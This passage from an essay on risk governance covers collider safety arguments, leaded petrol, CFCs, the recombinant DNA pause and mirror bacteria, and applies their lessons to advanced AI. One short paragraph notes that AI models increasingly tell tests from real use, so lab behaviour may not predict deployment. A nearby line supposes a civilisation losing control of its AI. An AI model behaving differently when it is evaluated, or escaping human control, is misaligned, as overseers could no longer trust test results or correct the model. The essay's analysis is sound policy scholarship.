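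A Swiss court dismissed another suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency halt in a short email that gave no reasons. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), Germany's constitutional court rejected a woman's complaint because she could not coherently explain how the disaster would happen.

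None of these courts held a full hearing on the physics. The objectors bore the burden of proof, and most of the people who assessed the collider's safety for CERN worked there. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, found the same arrangement in the United States, where government agencies decide for themselves whether their own experiments are safe enough. Brookhaven had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

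### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not adopt that number, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

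The vertical bar means "given that". The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Say that the report looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Say too that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe probably won't happen, and give it a chance of one in a thousand. Then

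P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Allowing for error matters only when the stated risk is very low. If the report had put the risk at 10 percent, the same allowance would barely have changed it.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is a mild assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical research which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate should be higher. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in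 about 11 percent of the statistical results.

These rates come mostly from medicine, and physics may do better, but physicists make mistakes too. Ord and colleagues sort these mistakes by whether they occur in the calculation, in the model of the situation or in the underlying theory. The designers of Castle Bravo made the second kind when they left a reaction out of their model. Lord Kelvin made the third kind when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of failing, which is vastly larger than the risk it was supposed to establish. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case ignored survivorship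 bias.

The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what value to give it. In the example, if it is as low as one in a billion, the total risk stays at one in a billion. If catastrophe is certain whenever the argument fails, the total is one in a thousand. The total therefore depends on a guess and can vary by a factor of a million. A mistake in a proof that something is safe is also not evidence that it is dangerous, as Jaffe and colleagues had said of the loopholes in the cosmic-ray argument. The formula is best used to show that a stated risk of one in a billion is not a known risk, so the decision is one under uncertainty rather than under risk.

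Ord and colleagues calculated how low the LHC's risk would have to be if its safety argument were flawed. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good reason to assume that it was, and thought CERN should not treat its 2008 report as the last word. But they praised Giddings and Mangano for layering their arguments so that each covers some of the cases in which another fails. Any black holes the LHC produced should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and ordinary matter would stop them. Cosmic rays would then already have filled the Earth and the Sun with such black holes, yet both have survived. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, the survival of white dwarfs would still rule out the dangerous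 kinds.

Ord and colleagues argue that the same reasoning does not forbid every act that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two risks cancel. A collider is different because physicists could describe, step by step, how it might destroy the Earth.

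### What would count as a natural experiment for AI

Cosmic rays gave physicists evidence about the feared collider disaster, so they did not have to rely on weighing an imagined disaster against an imagined discovery. Cosmic rays had already caused collisions of the same kind, at energies at least as high, an enormous number of times, and a disaster would have left traces that astronomers could see. This evidence still has to be checked again for each larger machine. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) reworks it for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

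AI developers have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence for a system more capable than any that exists. Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their own limits on the risk of catastrophe do not generally apply to disasters that become possible only after people invent a technology. Years of harmless use are good evidence about continuing to use the same AI model in the same way, but much weaker evidence about its successor, because earlier AI models are less capable than the next one, whereas cosmic rays were more powerful than the collider. Good behaviour in a laboratory test has the same weakness as the Moon's survival, because the conditions may differ in a way that changes the outcome. This is a particular concern for AI because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

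The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is also weak evidence that advanced AI is safe. Tegmark and Bostrom included a hostile race of space-colonising robots among their possible catastrophes, and the Earth's long survival is some evidence that such robots are rare. But a civilisation that lost control of its AI and died out on its own planet might leave nothing for astronomers to find.

A real equivalent would be many independent cases in which AI systems at least as capable as the proposed one had at least as much freedom to act, and in which people would have noticed a loss of control. For some narrower harms, researchers can run the experiment themselves, for example by comparing how far people get on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

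## Leaded petrol and CFCs: harm nobody foresaw and harm that was foretold

Physicists imagined that the atmosphere might burn or that the Earth might turn into strange matter, but neither disaster happened. Many other technologies caused harm that the people responsible did not expect. The American sociologist Robert Merton explained why such surprises happen in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936).

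One reason people fail to foresee consequences is ignorance, since they often have to act before they can learn what will follow. Another is error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. People may also want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may act on a basic value without considering the consequences. Merton took his example from Max Weber's account of Protestantism, in which hard work and thrift made believers rich and wealth then weakened their faith. Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts. Marx forecast growing misery for workers, but socialist preaching encouraged them to organise, which slowed the decline.

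Ignorance is usually a better excuse for causing harm than the pursuit of immediate interests. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, did harm in both ways. He put lead in petrol despite warnings that it would poison the public. He also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants whose main danger nobody could have predicted at the time.

### The warnings about lead

In 1921 Midgley was trying to stop engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. He found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the petrol prevented it. The mixture went on sale in 1923, and General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation to produce the additive, choosing a name that left out the word "lead".

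Doctors had known for centuries that lead damages the nerves. Herbert Needleman and David Gee, in a chapter for the European Environment Agency, describe a warning that reached the US Public Health Service in 1922. Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, predicted that lead dust would linger in the air over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the chairman of General Motors about the danger. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data, though he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

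In October 1924 a worker at a plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and ran about saying that three people were coming at him. He died in a mental hospital, and four colleagues died within days. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, four in five of the affected workers had convulsions. At least six more men died at two other plants. Workers called one of these plants the "house of butterflies" because so many of them saw imaginary insects.

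Just after the fifth death at Bayway, the government's Bureau of Mines published animal tests that found no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the tests, and the Ethyl Corporation had the right to approve drafts of the report. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

### Kehoe's rule

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. A month earlier, in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. At the conference Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, said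 that a company could control conditions inside a factory but nobody could control the whole country. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl, gave the industry its most effective argument. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, quotes his promise that if anyone showed an actual hazard, "the distribution of gasoline with lead in it will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, Kehoe said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. This position, which became known as the Kehoe rule, put the burden of proof on the critics. A New York doctor proposed the reverse, keeping the product off the market until someone conclusively showed that it was not poisonous. Some recent proposals would similarly place the burden of proof on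 AI developers.

Kehoe had a point, because the critics had little evidence of harm to the public, and withdrawing every suspected product would leave few on the market. But his rule was a poor fit for lead, which builds up in the body over years, so sales would continue while researchers waited for the damage to appear. Nriagu cites the historian Alan Loeb, who observed that Ethyl did well either way. The company would be proved right if lead was harmless, and if it wasn't, the public would bear the damage during the long time it took to prove the harm. The industry could also influence how long that took, because it paid for the research.

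The conference asked for an expert committee, which examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers in seven months. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol. But it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the investigation. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice to leave further studies to the industry. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all the research on the additive for the next 40 years.

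The committee's conclusion was defensible on the evidence it had, but dropping the study that would have tested it was much less defensible. The government left nobody to check whether the conclusion was right, much as the barge owner in Learned Hand's case had left nobody on board to watch the barge.

The conference did not discuss other ways to stop engine knock either, although the Surgeon General had planned to spend days on them. In a panel in the same European chapter, the historian Bill Kovarik recounts that in 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol with 30 percent alcohol, and praised the fuel for burning cleanly without knocking. Alcohol made from farm waste would have been expensive, at two dollars a gallon by Midgley's estimate. But by 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were saying that scientists knew of no alternative to lead.

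### How the evidence changed

Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers in a remote Mexican village. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. His reasoning was flawed because comparing heavily exposed people with people who have also absorbed some lead hides much of the harm.

The geochemist Clair Patterson exposed the flaw in 1965. He had worked out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in rocks, but lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples, so he set out to learn where it came from. By Caltech's account, he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. He argued that Kehoe had mistaken a typical amount for a natural one. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it.

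Regulators began to act before the medical evidence was complete. As *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits in 1972, reasoning that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's right to act on a significant risk. Car design also helped. Most new American cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters.

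Evidence of harm at lower doses followed. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* reports that in 1979 Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the teeth of children with no signs of poisoning, and found that those with more lead did worse on intelligence tests and behaved worse at school. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which nearly 80 percent of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American health authorities now recommend action at 3.5. Children's blood lead fell quickly as countries removed lead from petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the Washington conference.

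Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, a figure cited in *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide*. That is about 2.6 points per person. They estimated lead exposure from national blood surveys for people born recently enough, and from petrol sales records for older generations, then applied the IQ loss per unit of blood lead found in earlier studies. The total is uncertain, partly because blood tests do not show whether lead came from petrol or paint, but even half of it would be an enormous loss.

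### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues found that a CFC could do the same job without being poisonous or flammable. He showed this to other chemists in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, foam and spray cans.

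CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also allowed them to damage the atmosphere. Nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the planet's ozone. In 1930 scientists were only starting to work out how ozone forms there, and no instrument could have detected CFCs in the open air. James Lovelock invented a sensitive enough detector in 1957. He later found a CFC in the air all along a voyage from Britain to Antarctica, but wrote in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard".

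A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, described the hazard in *Nature*. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits CFCs and releases chlorine atoms, which set off two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃). In the second, a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts reaches the ground.

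DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health. Kehoe had made a similar promise in 1925, but this time universities and government agencies did much of the research. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed a clear loss of ozone. The case for going further then seemed to weaken, as the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent by 1984.

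In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", because the models omitted reactions on the surface of icy clouds that form in the polar winter, much as the designers of Castle Bravo had omitted a reaction in lithium. An American satellite had also recorded low values, but software flagged them as probable errors. The British team could trust its result because the station had measured ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs.

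In September 1987, while aircraft were still gathering the evidence that chlorine caused the ozone hole, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. In 2018 researchers monitoring the atmosphere reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Others traced much of the rise to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

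The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last so long. A United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UN estimate that action since 1987 will have prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Such figures come from comparing the real world with a modelled one without the treaty. The CFC case is also an example of Merton's last category, because people acted on the warning and prevented the harm it predicted.

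Leaded petrol was a failure to heed warnings. Experts knew that lead was poisonous, told the government how it would reach the public, and asked for studies that nobody independent carried out. Introducing CFCs was a failure of foresight. Midgley had tested for the dangers chemists then knew about, and only later science and decades of measurements revealed the one they had missed. The producers did resist controls after 1974, but that was a different mistake from introducing the product in 1930.

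### Do warnings usually turn out to be right?

The European Environment Agency has collected many such histories in two volumes. The first, published in 2001, includes asbestos, CFCs and other hazards, and its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, covers when the first credible warning came and what the authorities did about it. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), includes the history of leaded petrol. In case after case, scientists warned of harm and governments took decades to respond.

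Both volumes mainly collect warnings that came true, so they do not show that governments should heed most warnings. Suppose companies introduce 1,000 products and 20 do serious harm. Experts warned about 18 of those 20, but also about 180 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the harmful products will find that 90 percent of them came with a warning. But someone deciding whether to heed a new warning needs to know how many warnings prove correct, which here is 18 of 198, or one in eleven. Those odds may well justify further research or a cheap substitute, but they make a much weaker case for a ban.

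A list of disasters omits warnings that did not come true, and these are easy to find. In the early 1970s prominent scientists and ethicists warned that in vitro fertilisation might produce damaged children. More than ten million people have since been born through IVF, and most are healthy. Such a list also omits the benefits lost when caution stops a useful technology, a loss that matters in the histories of nuclear power and Golden Rice.

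The agency's editors knew about the gap. For the 2001 volume, they asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner then searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as genuine. A case qualified only if the suspected risk had led to regulation and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk did not exist.

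One of the four was the American swine flu programme of 1976. After an outbreak at an army base, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people. The feared epidemic never came, but some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disease, and several died. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong given what officials knew. The other three cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize to guard against a crop disease.

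Finding only four false alarms among 88 cases does not mean that the other 84 were real dangers. The paper's table lists 28 as real risks and 32 as unresolved. The other 24 did not qualify as false alarms for various reasons, for example because no government had acted. Of the cases the paper treats as settled (28 real risks and four false alarms), one in eight was a false alarm. If every unresolved case also turned out to be a false alarm, the total would rise from four to 36.

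Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the criteria also made it too easy to classify a risk as real. In some cases Hansen and his co-authors had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Their list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe.

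The 88 cases were not a fair sample of warnings either. Many came from publications by people looking for overreaction, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The review of the 88 cases is therefore better evidence that critics of regulation were often wrong to call an alarm false than of how often precaution is mistaken. A danger that people act on in time can later look as if it was never serious, and one of the alleged false alarms was the destruction of the ozone layer.

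Allan Mazur used later science to judge the warnings in 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed without regard to how the warnings turned out. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised institutions were right more often than those from government agents or campaigners, and the amount of press coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was right. The sample is small and covers only health scares that reached the news, but it suggests that false alarms are much more common than the figure of four in 88 implies.

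### Time to correct a mistake

Both of Midgley's products did their damage slowly enough for people to measure it and respond. Exposure fell once factories stopped making them, quickly for lead and over decades for CFCs. This did not help children whom lead had already harmed, since the effects are mostly permanent, but enough of society remained intact to run the studies, pass the laws and switch to substitutes. Histories of technology have the same survivorship bias that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the argument that colliders are safe, so a long record of corrected errors is poor evidence that the next one will be correctable.

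Even with CFCs, the world avoided worse harm partly by luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine in place of chlorine. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone far more effectively. Crutzen thought the world would then have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before chemists understood the cause.

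## Two pauses in biology: recombinant DNA in 1974 and mirror bacteria in 2024

Leaded petrol and CFCs spread around the world for decades before governments restricted them. Biologists have twice tried to act sooner by holding off on certain experiments. In 1974 they paused some of the first work on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The pause lasted about seven months and ended with rules that let most of the work resume. In 2024 another group asked scientists to refrain indefinitely from creating mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

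### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called Berg to ask what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and settled in people, and Berg shelved the experiment. Within two years other researchers had found simpler ways to splice DNA, and biologists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

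Berg led the committee that answered. Its eleven members included James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. In a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee worried that a dangerous gene might spread far beyond the laboratory, because *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

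The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay or even end some worthwhile research. It asked for an international meeting early the next year to review the question. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all observed the halt.

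### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. They had hardly any new data about the hazards. They still agreed that most of the work should go ahead, provided that the containment matched the estimated danger (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1975).

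The statement set out four levels of containment. The lowest required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not to eat or smoke at the bench. The second also barred outsiders and prohibited sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. The third required lower air pressure than in the surrounding building, so that air leaked in rather than out. The highest required air locks, showers and treatment of all waste. The statement kept some experiments off limits, such as splicing genes from the most dangerous germs.

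Nobody could measure the danger, so the participants ranked experiments by reasoning about their risks. They assigned the lowest level to splicing DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. They assigned the third level to experiments with DNA from mammals and birds, because that DNA might contain hidden viruses able to infect people.

Researchers could also weaken the bacteria so that any that escaped would die. The participants expected such strains to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". They agreed that precautions should be strictest at the start, then be relaxed or tightened as evidence came in. This was a middle course between the Kehoe rule, which kept leaded petrol on sale until critics proved harm, and the World Charter for Nature, which would have stopped the research until its potential harms were fully understood.

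### The 1976 guidelines and why they were relaxed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacteria from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the spliced DNA outside the laboratory. An EK3 strain also had to have passed tests in animals or people. Researchers could use a less secure laboratory if they used a safer strain. For example, splicing random pieces of monkey DNA required either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain.

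A committee at each university checked the plans, and scientists who broke the rules could lose their NIH grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many said they would follow them.

Over the next three years, the evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than feared. Volunteers who swallowed the standard laboratory strain got rid of it within days. Infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to make this strain capable of causing an epidemic. The same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a stray piece of animal DNA would rarely work inside a bacterium.

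NIH scientists also tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus.

The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. Much of the evidence concerned a single bacterial strain, so it supported looser rules for that strain more strongly than for gene splicing in general. The NIH therefore kept special review for some experiments, including those with genes for potent toxins.

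### The price and the critics

The halt itself disrupted little research, since it covered two types of experiment for about seven months and other work in the field carried on. The guidelines were more disruptive. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, which required a P4 laboratory. The group flew to Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological weapons defence, and worked there for weeks in protective clothing, but found that rat DNA had contaminated the samples. A team that included the new company Genentech succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, a method the rules restricted less. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale a few years later, so this delay does not seem to have harmed patients much. Nobody knows how many other projects scientists dropped or never began because of the guidelines.

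Watson thought all of this was a waste. He had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he argued for ending the halt, and in 1977 he wrote in *The New Republic* that the fear had no basis. He said that nobody had any evidence of harm, and that biologists had worked for years with real disease germs and tumour viruses under much lighter rules.

Watson proved right about the danger. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg wrote that researchers had done countless recombinant DNA experiments without any known hazard to public health. But this does not show that the halt was a mistake, just as the bridge holding did not show that Hansson's engineer was right to leave it alone. The evidence from the volunteers, the mice and the interrupted genes came later or was not yet widely known. Watson's comparison with ordinary germs is a better argument, because anyone could have made it in 1974, but it supports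 a short halt and moderate rules at least as well as it supports no halt or rules. Berg was less sure than either side. *Distillations*, a history of science magazine, quotes him telling an interviewer in 1977 that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again.

Other critics thought the organisers had asked too little. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said at the start of the meeting that it would not cover biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. Keeping to laboratory safety helped the participants agree within four days, but it left out a danger that already existed. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was then setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that went on to use genetic engineering to develop weapons. The halt may have been universal in open laboratories, but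 it could not stop a government from working in secret.

The public had no say either. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents to study them. After months of hearings the panel recommended allowing the research with a few extra safeguards. Its members were not specialists, but they reached much the same conclusion as the NIH, which weakens the argument that the subject was too technical for outsiders.

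### Why scientists kept to the halt

Few laboratories could splice DNA in 1974, and they depended on each other for materials. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had developed the most useful ring of DNA for carrying genes into bacteria, sent it only to researchers who promised not to use it for the experiments that worried the committee. Most of the laboratories also relied on money from a handful of public funders, such as the NIH and Britain's Medical Research Council.

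The scientists who called for the halt led the field and were giving up their own experiments. The halt they asked for was narrow and likely to end with the planned meeting. Nobody was earning money from the technique yet, since Genentech was founded only in 1976. Berg argued in 2008 that this mattered a great deal, because scientists at public institutions could speak without worrying about an employer's profits. Proposals to halt AI development lack most of these advantages.

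### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its molecules would fit together as well as those of an ordinary bacterium, but many would not fit the molecules of other living things.

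Much of an immune system works by recognising the shape of germs' molecules, and it may not recognise the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill bacteria also depend on molecular shape, as do most antibiotics. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants while facing few of the things that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They would probably find less to eat, because many nutrients are also handed and would be the wrong way round for them, but some nutrients have no handedness, and mirror bacteria could use those as well as ordinary bacteria do.

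In December 2024, 38 scientists set out this danger in *Science*. Several had wanted to build mirror life themselves. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, reports that most of them were sceptical at first. One of them, the geneticist George Church, had told *Wired* in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect people, according to the forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world*. The group concluded that it could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

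Adamala and colleagues rejected containment, the solution adopted at Asilomar, for mirror bacteria because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories and a weakened strain might evolve to overcome its weakness. Even if neither happened, someone else could copy the work and leave out the safeguards. The group asked that nobody create mirror organisms, even contained ones, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. They also asked funders to refuse such projects and governments to consider controls on some of the steps toward making mirror organisms. They wanted no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

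The halt on mirror bacteria came before anyone could make them. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts that capability 10 to 30 years away as of November 2026. Collingridge warned that a technology is easiest to change while people know least about its effects. In this case, biologists think they know enough about the worst effect to act while stopping is still easy. No company sells mirror bacteria, and no laboratory is known to be trying to make them.

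### What scientific and international bodies have decided

Most of the bodies that have considered the question agree with the warning. In early 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar drew up a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism* that 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed the statement by April. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

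The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concluded that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and seemed to offer few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. A month later, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, that called for "red lines" and a global forum to set them well before anyone could build a mirror organism. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is drafting more specific recommendations for governments.

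None of these statements binds anyone. Funders have more power because they can withhold money. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have said since the warning that they will not pay for such work, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to a list of subjects open to misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not agreed on a moratorium. It seemed to him "a simple ask" to ban research aimed directly at creating mirror life.

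It is harder to decide what to do about research that might help someone create mirror life by accident or later on. The main dispute is about mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror version could make useful mirror proteins in a test tube, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists want to forbid making mirror ribosomes, while others think this would give up real medical benefits when making a mirror cell could be forbidden separately.

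Only some of the conditions that helped in 1974 are present. Few laboratories have the skills, and the benefits they would give up look small. But the halt would have to last for decades or for good, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board expects continued progress to make the work cheaper and simpler, so more people could attempt it. An agreement among today's leading laboratories would not bind everyone who could then do the work.

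### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the year of the Berg letter, economists worked out why a delay can be valuable even to someone who does not fear risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of unspoilt land. An owner who preserves it this year can still develop it next year, but development cannot be undone. If the owner expects to learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has an extra value, a form of option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry showed independently, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, that people who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

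The earlier even gamble, which turns a world worth 100 into one worth either 200 or 0, shows how it works. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 100. Now suppose that a delay costing 5 will reveal which outcome the project would have. If the news is good, people go ahead and get 200. If it is bad, they cancel the project and keep 100. Waiting is worth

0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 145

which is 45 more than acting now. If the delay teaches nothing, people face the same gamble at the end of it, worth 100, and have paid 5 for the wait. Waiting is then worth 95, which is worse than acting at once.

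Real research usually falls somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the delay produces a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever way the project would turn out. Half the time the test will be favourable, and going ahead will then be worth 0.8 × 200 = 160. The other half of the time people will cancel and keep 100. Waiting is worth

0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 125

With these numbers, the delay is worthwhile as long as the test is right more than 55 percent of the time. A rather poor test is enough because the delay does little harm and the possible loss is large. But the calculation assumes that people will cancel after a bad result and that nobody else will go ahead in the meantime. If either assumption is wrong, the delay is much less useful.

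The value of a pause therefore depends on what people learn during it and can act on. Bostrom's later calculation about when to launch superintelligence also depends mainly on this. By this standard, the seven-month pause of 1974 and 1975 looks modest, because it produced almost no data about the hazards. It mainly produced an agreement on how to resume the work with enough protection to study them, and the informative experiments came afterwards.

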